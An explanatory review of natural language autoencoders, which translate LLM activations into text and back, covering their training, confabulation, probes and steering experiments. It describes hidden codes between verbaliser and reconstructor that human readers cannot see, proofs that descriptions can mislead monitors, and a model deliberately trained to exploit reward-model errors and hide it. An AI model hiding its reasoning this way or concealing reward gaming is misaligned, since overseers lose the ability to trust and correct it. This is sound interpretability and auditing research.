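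Two projects came up with this idea independently. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, compares it to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should give roughly the original sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic for much larger models. They call the pair of models a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An NLA rebuilds activations from English text, whereas an SAE rebuilds them from dictionary entries.

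### From activation to text and back

The two halves of an NLA are the verbaliser and the *reconstructor*. Both start as copies of the target model, and the round trip works as follows:

1. The target model processes a text. The researchers save its activation $h$ at one layer and position, and scale it to length 1.
2. The software multiplies $h$ by a large constant and inserts it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word. The prompt asks for a description of what the vector means.
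3. The verbaliser writes a description $z$ made up of four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ inside a prompt of its own.
5. A learned linear map converts the reconstructor's activation at its last token into the rebuilt activation $\hat h$.

The map is needed because the reconstructor processes a description, while the target produced $h$ when processing the original text. Šekrst and Geld explain that activations from these two situations lie in different regions of the same space.

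Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2$$

To report how well an NLA does, the researchers compare this error with that of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

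Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. An NLA reconstructs the first as (0.8, 0.6) and the second exactly. The squared errors are 0.4 and 0, averaging 0.2, so the FVE is $1-0.2/0.5=0.6$. The first reconstruction is hardly better than the average activation, so the FVE can be respectable even when some reconstructions are very poor.

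Chalnev scored reconstructions by cosine similarity instead, but for vectors of length 1 the two measures are equivalent:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2=2-2\cos(h,\hat h)$$

Chalnev's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of around 0.8. The first reconstruction in the example has the same similarity, so this number doesn't show how much a system has learned unless we also know how much the activations vary.

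### How the two models learn

Training was unstable when the verbaliser and reconstructor started as exact copies of the target, because a verbaliser not used to reading activations wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a *warm start*. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's list included the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The verbaliser learned to write such lists from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

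The method begins with example descriptions that Claude wrote from the text without seeing the activation. Nobody has to know that these descriptions are correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study carefully.

After the warm start, training no longer needs Claude's summaries. At each step, the verbaliser describes a batch of activations, the reconstructor rebuilds them from the descriptions, and both models are updated. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the squared error between $\hat h$ and $h$ directly determines how to adjust each of its weights.

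The verbaliser needs a different method because it affects the error only through the words it picks, and the regression signal can't pass back through a choice of words. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more or less probable according to a reward. Here the reward for describing $h$ with $z$ is

$$r(h,z)=-\|h-\hat h\|^2$$

In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares their rewards. If four descriptions lead to reconstruction errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the second more probable because its error is below the average of 0.3, and the third less probable because its error is above it.

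A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the way it wrote after the warm start. With $\pi$ for the verbaliser's current probabilities over next tokens and $\pi_0$ for those after the warm start, training maximises something like

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(h,z)\,]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the verbaliser becomes certain to write a token that previously had a probability of one half, the divergence at that point is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. For a token that had a probability of one in a thousand, it is $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$. Strings of gibberish are therefore costly, but a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it may cost almost nothing.

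The reconstruction objective compares two vectors, so it doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. A false sentence gets the full reward if it leads the reconstructor to the right vector. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, reached nearly the usual FVE even after a warm start on deliberately false statements. Whether training on reconstruction produces informative or true descriptions therefore has to be measured.

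### Does the text become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each NLA reads a layer two-thirds of the way through its target. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount. FVE ended at 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves a fifth to two-fifths of the variation unexplained. Training without correct answers takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

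To find out whether the descriptions had also become more informative, the researchers used five tests in which they knew, at least roughly, what the activation should contain. These included classifying the text, identifying how it continues, inferring traits of the user that the context implies, such as occupation, and detecting whether a hint influenced the model's reasoning. Performance improved during training for all three models, but some gains were small. In the classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% after the warm start to 86% at the end, so it had already learned most of what it needed for this test by imitating Claude's summaries.

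The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbaliser. They also point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful mainly for comparing stages of training. FVE is also not a good way to compare NLAs for different models, since the NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests.

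Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a more demanding test on three smaller open models. They paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. A judge model answered the question about one text using either that text's description or its partner's. A description that says only that somebody lent a book would be equally useful for both texts. On average, the right answer was between 1.8 and 3 times as probable with the right description as with the partner's after the warm start, and between 3.3 and 11 times as probable after a few hundred training steps.

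This is better evidence that reconstruction adds specific information, but the descriptions' helpfulness improved less than the ratio suggests. Most of the ratio's rise came from the partner's description becoming more misleading. With the right description, the judge gave the right answer a typical probability of 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% later, compared with 50% for guessing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction teaches a general skill of reading activations. They took versions of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser from four stages of training and taught each to answer questions about activations, using Pan and colleagues' data. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 without this earlier training, but the version with only the warm start sometimes beat those that also had reinforcement learning. Verbalisers first trained to predict the words before an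 activation often did about as well and took less compute to train. It is therefore unclear whether reconstruction adds much to simpler training for answering questions.

The descriptions generally agreed with the SAE features that were active at the same point. This is some evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but the comparison is lenient. The verbaliser's claims are often more specific than an SAE label, so a description that names the wrong Korean king would still match a label such as "Korean history".

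### Information that the description leaves out

The text also omits information that simpler methods can read. Chalnev's system is much smaller than Anthropic's. It uses the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, descriptions of up to 128 tokens, and a warm start on question answering and predicting nearby words. Its descriptions were distinctive, since the reconstruction of an activation was closest to the right original out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev then asked GPT-5 yes-or-no questions about each text, with the description as its main evidence, and compared the answers with those of a linear probe on the same activation:

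| Property of the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| About sport | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe had the advantage of training on the exact question. The system failed on language because it had trained only on English. Training on several languages raised the result to 78.5%.

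Arithmetic is a clearer example of how selective the descriptions are. Chalnev gave Qwen expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and had the system describe the activation just before the answer. The descriptions gave the exact answer in 46% of cases when it had one digit and never when it had two or three. They mostly contained numbers such as 5, 10 and 12, regardless of the problem. For two-digit answers, a linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time, so the failure can't be explained by missing information or a lack of words for it. Chalnev attributes it to the reward, which favours guessing the surrounding text. The correct answer probably makes up a small part of the activation, and describing it would improve the reconstruction only slightly.

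### Hidden codes and copied input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected two ways reconstruction might succeed without useful descriptions. In the first, called *steganography*, the verbaliser and the reconstructor develop a hidden code, so the text carries information a human reader can't see. This could happen because the models train together, and any convention they both follow improves the reward.

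To look for a code, the researchers rewrote the descriptions and checked whether the reconstructor could still use them:

| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the passages | small drop |
| Paraphrase | small drop |
| Translate into French | small drop |
| Remove contradictory claims | substantial drop |
| Shorten to two or three sentences | substantial drop |

The first three changes preserve the meaning but would destroy any code in the order of the passages, the choice between synonyms or the spelling of English words. The drops they caused did not grow during training. The last two changes remove information as well as altering the wording, so a drop is not clear evidence of a code. The researchers found little sign of steganography, though they think enough further training would probably produce it.

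These tests would miss a code that uses false content, because paraphrasing or translating a description leaves an invented name in place. The reconstructor could still use that name to get information that a human reader would not. There is some evidence that this happens. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) found that about 90% of the specific claims in an NLA's descriptions had no support in the text, but that replacing the names and numbers with others damaged reconstruction more than changing the topic did.

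The second expected failure is copying. If the verbaliser wrote out the text the target had been reading, the reconstructor could process it as the target did and produce a similar activation. Chalnev considers the incentive to copy especially strong because the reconstructor is a version of the same model.

Anthropic's NLAs occasionally quote whole sentences from the input. They cannot always copy the whole input, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts can be longer. But a description could still mostly reproduce the last few sentences, which often matter most for the current activation. In Chalnev's examples, the descriptions usually seemed to reflect only the words just before the activation, although at a full stop they often summarised the sentence.

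One experiment shows that descriptions can contain information that wasn't copied from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that were each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Three of them were fine-tuned from the same original model and were given the same user message. A verbaliser trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each. The difference must have come from the activations, because the text was the same. However, fine-tuning on a secret word may leave an unusually strong trace, so the result doesn't show how much of an ordinary description goes beyond the text.

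### How much of the text is false?

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations. In the 1519 example, a typical error would be to say correctly that the passage concerns Korean historical records but name a source it never mentions. Lek and colleagues give a starker example, in which the text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly indicated that the text gives a real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" as that name.

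Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this for Opus 4.6 by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. Zhang and Turner report that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text.

Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model answered questions from the descriptions alone, and in a separate test it checked the descriptions' assertions against the text:

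| Target model | Classification | Right continuation out of ten | Assertions that are unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A reader can pick the right continuation almost every time from descriptions in which more than three-quarters of the claims are unsupported. Recognising the continuation requires only the topic, the style and perhaps the last few words, so a good score on informativeness tests is little evidence that any given sentence is true.

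Training on reconstruction did not reduce confabulation for the Claude models, as the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout. A drop might have been expected, since deleting true claims from a description hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that the reward probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly.

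Later work on smaller models weakens that argument. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and on all three the share of unsupported assertions rose as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with the normal warm start and found that the plausibility of its claims, as judged against the text, fell from 21% to 7.6%. The studies use different judges and definitions of error, so their absolute rates are not comparable, but both groups saw confabulation increase within their own training runs. Neither group worked on a model as large as Opus 4.6, and the effect may depend on the size of the target model or the details of the training.

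An increase would make sense given the reward. If an activation encodes that a person's real name comes next, but not clearly which name, including any name in the description may give a closer reconstruction than leaving it out. Lek and colleagues make the general point that a useful cue can earn a reward even when it is unsupported. Stating that the name is unclear increases the verbaliser's reward only if those words also help the reconstructor.

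Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token's activation were more often true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Both rules are sensible, but neither guarantees that a claim is true. More than a third of the thematic claims about Opus 4.6's input were unsupported, and neighbouring activations are similar enough that they could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake.

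A more serious difficulty is that these rates cover only claims about the input, which anyone with the text can check. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the example of a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it. Claims that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a test can't be checked against the text, and nobody knows whether they are more or less reliable than claims about the input. Anthropic looks for support from independent methods before relying on such claims.

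### One layer at a time

Each of Anthropic's NLAs reads activations from a single layer, so its descriptions can't include information that the target has already discarded or not yet computed. In the invented example of the exhibition that opened in 1932, a description from an early layer might include the year and the museum notice but not the comparison that rules out smaller numbers, which takes place several layers later.

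The choice of layer affects what an NLA's descriptions mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a model with a hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive, but those from NLAs two-thirds of the way through did not. A researcher examining an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose, so a topic's absence from the descriptions is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

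Describing every token is also impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

Even accurate descriptions from every layer might show "Dallas" at one layer and "Texas" at the next without showing that the first led to the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently don't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a *natural language transcoder*, which adapts the NLA design to explain the computation between an earlier layer and a later one. This would bring the text closer to describing the model's steps, but the work is still in progress.

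## Does a description that reconstructs an activation also explain it?

NLA training rewards a description when the reconstructor can recover the right activation from it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can make this possible by identifying the activation, without saying anything true about what the activation does in the model. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a man well enough for the police to pick him out without describing what he did on the night in question.

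### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Their main example is a description with two clauses. It says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. Suppose that both clauses are true, and compare three versions of the description:

| What follows the clause about "sorry" | What the reader learns about the state's role |
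|---|---|
| the model is deciding to soften bad news | the truth |
| nothing | nothing |
| the model is estimating the reader's social class | something false |

If the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" are enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, all three versions get the same score. A researcher could tell them apart by suppressing the state, because only the true version predicts that this will make the model blunter.

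Šekrst and Geld present this as a limiting case. In practice, almost any extra words will move the reconstructed activation a little. They claim that a clause's effect on the score depends on where it moves the reconstruction, not on whether the clause is true.

This is hard to dispute for claims about what a state causes, because its effects depend on later layers. Two models could be identical up to the layer the NLA reads but differ after it, so that the "sorry" state softens the answer in one and does nothing in the other. Both models have the same activations at that layer on every text, so any description scored with the same reconstructor gets the same score for both, even though the clause about softening bad news is true of only one.

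The argument is weaker when a claim about a state's role also helps to identify the state. A model's activation may differ slightly between breaking bad news and quoting someone else's apology, although both involve the word "sorry". The clause about softening bad news would then distinguish the two cases and improve the reconstruction. A true explanation can therefore improve reconstruction, but any other phrase that the verbaliser used consistently for the same case would work equally well once the reconstructor had learned it.

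Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a proof. Let $V$ be the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any rule that exchanges texts one for one. For example, $\sigma$ might swap "softening bad news" and "estimating the reader's social class" wherever they occur. If we apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbaliser writes and have the reconstructor undo it before reading, then

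$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The rebuilt activations and the FVE are exactly the same, but a person reading the description now gets the wrong purpose. So no FVE, however high, can guarantee that readers learn the truth. The proof shows only that this mismatch is possible, and Denamganaï allows that good reconstruction might still come with true descriptions in the NLAs that people actually train.

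### Starting from false summaries

Zhang and Turner changed the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start to test whether descriptions that reconstruct an activation also explain it. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's published code, but with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their control, which used ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version.

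Two of the variants added irrelevant material to the summaries. In one, every summary ended with a version of the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its descriptions the same way, but reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the other, Claude wrote the summaries to express a love of Carthage, for instance by comparing a list of retailers to the city's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with affection.

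The reward should produce this. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor identify which one to rebuild. The verbaliser gets a higher reward by using those tokens for something that varies between activations.

For the third variant, Zhang and Turner told Claude to work out the important features of each text and then write something related but false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the resulting NLA's claims against 1,000 new texts:

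| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbaliser's descriptions, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the reconstruction gap, but 99.3% of the claims from the false start were still implausible. "Plausible" here means true of the text, because nobody knows which claims are true of the computation. The control's low rate is consistent with what Lek and colleagues found with Anthropic's own NLA for the same model.

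Training removed Carthage but kept most of the falsehoods, probably because a false claim can still help the reconstructor if it changes with the activation.

However, Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. For a passage that broke off at "wheat", it invented a numbered list of seven grains but gave the last word as "wheat". This accuracy may matter a great deal, because Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA using only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The NLA warm-started on false summaries may therefore have relied mainly on a small true part of each description. Alternatively, its false claims may have been related to the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use. A warm start on summaries that also misquote the final token would help to decide between these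 explanations.

The model and the dataset were also small. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, so the very low rates may not carry over to larger models. But that NLA's FVE was only 0.61, lower than the 0.68 reached from the false start, so the comparison doesn't support using FVE as a measure of truth. In a quick follow-up, another NLA first learned to quote the last 64 tokens. It ended up writing loose imitations of the input, with an FVE of 0.67. Three very different kinds of description therefore reconstructed activations about equally well.

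### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a connection between truth and reconstruction inside individual descriptions. Using the claims about Opus 4.6's input that Claude Haiku 4.5 had checked against the text, they deleted one claim $c$ at a time from its description $z$ and measured how much the reconstruction error rose:

$$\|h-R(z\text{ without }c)\|^2-\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

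Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on whether any particular claim is true.

Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text. If it responded to truth, they argue, related and unrelated falsehoods would worsen the reconstruction equally. Their interpretation fits the results, but true claims are also the closest to the text, so the test can't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of truth.

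The result for related falsehoods fits the idea that a wrong name can earn more reward than no name. The right name would presumably earn even more, but the verbaliser may be unable to read it from the activation.

The researchers deleted only claims about the input text, so the test doesn't show whether the reconstruction would get worse without a claim about what the model was planning or why, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

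*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether reconstruction depends on which particular fact a description names, by changing claims instead of deleting them. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed them one at a time, leaving the rest of each description alone. On a scale where 0 is no better than a match with an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. Paraphrasing a description also made little difference, but masking its content words made the score collapse. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the description's general subject.

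The 2.1% is a lower bound because the method often misses content that is present. In a control, reconstruction scores recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The activations may also contain few specific facts, since a probe recovered these about a third as accurately as the gist. In contrast, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that replacing names and numbers did more damage than changing the topic. Replacing many details at once could have a large effect even if each matters little, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference.

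Dingeto also studied small models trained on stories made from templates, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser developed false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A second reconstructor, trained without this verbaliser's output, relied little on the false wording but still used the true claims. The original reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the claims with such false wording, and the second on 8% to 23%. A private convention like the one in Denamganaï's proof can therefore arise in standard training, at least in a toy setting.

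### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

The proof concerns what a reader learns from a description, and Denamganaï measured this for Anthropic's NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short true accounts of the conversation. For each true account, it also wrote up to eight altered versions that changed one or two details. A judge then had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were accounts of other conversations.

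Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so the measure is a gain like the one Mayne and colleagues used. The baseline is the judge's score when it reads a description from another conversation, and the gain is the improvement over that baseline as a share of the largest improvement possible.

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12% (chance is 0.5). The gain was 26% for Gemma, and 99.7% when the judge read the conversation itself. When the alternatives came from other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 using Qwen's descriptions. The descriptions usually let the judge identify the conversation, but they helped little in telling which of two similar accounts of it was true.

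The reconstructor from Gemma's NLA was at least as good as Qwen's own at using Qwen's descriptions to find the true account, so private conventions between a verbaliser and its reconstructor were not the main reason. Gemma's own reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's descriptions in one version of the test. Some of the information may have been missing from the activations, since each came from near the end of its conversation and a linear probe on it gained only 17%.

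These accounts were about the text, so they still don't test an explanation in Šekrst and Geld's sense. To test one, Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named one of the options, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Running each question again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer, which a reader cannot tell from the transcript.

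A linear probe on activations from just before the answer could detect whether the hint had changed it, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. The hint's effect is easy to describe in English, so the limits of language don't explain the omission.

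However, the probe may have detected whether the hint disagreed with the option the model would otherwise have chosen, rather than what caused the answer. The hint disagreed with that option whenever it changed the answer and agreed with it in the comparison cases, so detecting the disagreement would be enough to score well. The NLA also described the activation at only one position, and its descriptions of other positions might have mentioned the hint.

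Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A judge used the descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but neither further training nor changes to the method affected it after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe gives some reason to doubt this, but the models and tasks were different.

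Another of their tests bears more directly on how the model reached an answer. Qwen had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without written working, and a judge checked whether the description just before the answer named a technique that could plausibly produce it, such as Vieta's formulas. Descriptions named suitable techniques more often early in training but less often later, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that other information became more useful for reconstruction and replaced the techniques, which agrees with Šekrst and Geld's account of the reward. Descriptions still sometimes named a suitable technique, so training on reconstruction doesn't rule out statements about method. However, a technique that could produce the answer may not be the one the model used.

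### Steering with an edited description

A description makes a prediction if changing its words should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers made the following intervention:

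1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Give the original and the edited description to the reconstructor, and subtract the first rebuilt activation from the second to get a vector $\Delta$.
3. Add this vector to the model's real activation $h$ at the line break, with strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

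4. Let the model write the second line.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other results were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse". The Haiku NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the Opus NLA may have read a layer that matters less for the rhyme.

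Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the vector might only make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions at a token at the end of the code included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token only. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

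This is better evidence, because the edit changed only how the description characterised even numbers, and the answers moved in the direction expected from the new meaning. However, the effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward affect whether Opus gives even numbers in the first place, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

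Together, the two experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that has the expected effect on behaviour. The edited words therefore have an effect, unlike the second clause in Šekrst and Geld's limiting case. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the new word only points the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The evidence about what the state does came from observing the model's output after the intervention, not from the reconstruction score.

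Successful steering also doesn't show that the rest of a description is true. The description of the rabbit poem quoted several lines that were not in the prompt, and some of the edited words were in those lines. The experiment supports the theme of a rabbit at the end of the line, but not the sentences that mention it.

The experiments also do not show that the verbaliser was needed. The vector is the difference between the reconstructor's outputs for two texts, so a researcher might get much the same vector from the handwritten sentences "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalised". *VERS* (2026) uses edited descriptions to make models reason more briefly, but also does not compare them with generic handwritten text. If handwritten sentences worked equally well, the steering would show that the reconstructor is useful for controlling a model, but would be little evidence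 of how well the verbaliser describes the model's activations.

A random vector is also a weak control, as Eftekharizadeh's experiments on hints illustrated. A better control would be a vector produced by the same method from an unrelated edit to the same description, scaled to the same size, so that only the meaning of the edit differs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the reward experiment as evidence that the description captures the model's "latent belief" about its situation before it outputs a number. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could equally be a representation of the task's instructions, or a disposition towards a certain kind of output. Steering would affect all three in the same way. Follow-up tests could narrow the options. For instance, a belief that even numbers are penalised should also change the model's answer when somebody asks which numbers score best,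 whereas a disposition to write odd numbers should not. A stored instruction would probably change that answer too, so the test would not settle whether "belief" is the right word.

Šekrst and Geld suggest making edits like these a routine check on claims about what a state does. A researcher would edit the clause that states the purpose and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the activation does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations. In the "sorry" example, changing "soften bad news" to "state bad news bluntly" should make the model's answers blunter.

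The check doesn't require a known correct description, but the clause must predict a particular behaviour. "The model believes that it is being tested" is harder to check this way because, as Šekrst and Geld note, a state that only registered an artificial-looking prompt would be active in the same situations as such a belief and respond to the same manipulations.

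## What do descriptions reveal when a model's hidden traits are known?

An intervention can show that a description is wrong without showing what the right one is. To measure how often a method finds the right description, researchers need to know at least part of the answer in advance. One way to do this is to build a model with a known trait for the method to describe.

### Functions, compiled programs and planted traits

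The simplest approach is to write a function together with its description. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues did this for more than 2,000 functions. Some do arithmetic or edit strings of letters, and others imitate parts of a language model. To imitate a neuron for "plants and botany", for instance, the researchers instructed a language model to answer 1 if a word is associated with that topic and 0 if it is not. The neuron's "activation" is

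$$s=\frac{p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Words that people had associated with a topic averaged 0.85 and words from other topics averaged 0.08, so these functions mostly match their descriptions.

A system taking the test chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description of the function without seeing inside it. A judge model then uses the description to pick out which of three input-output pairs came from the function. This test is lenient because a description can pass while leaving out an exception. If a function returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, "Gives the capital of a country" would be enough to pick out Germany and Berlin. For functions like this, the benchmark also scores whether the system reports the exception.

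The best system tested on FIND, an agent that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local exceptions, like the overly broad labels researchers often get for SAE features. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the 48% doesn't indicate how well a current agent would do. But even a high score today would measure only how well an agent describes a function's outward behaviour, because FIND does not test descriptions of internal steps.

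Compiled networks have known internal steps. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what each variable is and where the network stores it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions Tracr and a newer compiler, ALTA, as projects that construct networks with known properties to test interpretability methods. But a compiler keeps variables separate, while training may pack many features into the same numbers, so a method could describe a compiled network perfectly and fail on a trained one.

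In the third approach, researchers train a hidden trait into an ordinary language model. The result is called a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. It is as complicated as any other language model, and the researchers know the trait and the training that produced it, but not which internal states produce the behaviour. A method that recovers the trait has found something true about the model, but this does not confirm any account of the internal steps that produce the behaviour.

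### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used it to test NLAs. The training had two stages:

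1. *Knowledge.* The model trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. *Behaviour.* Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

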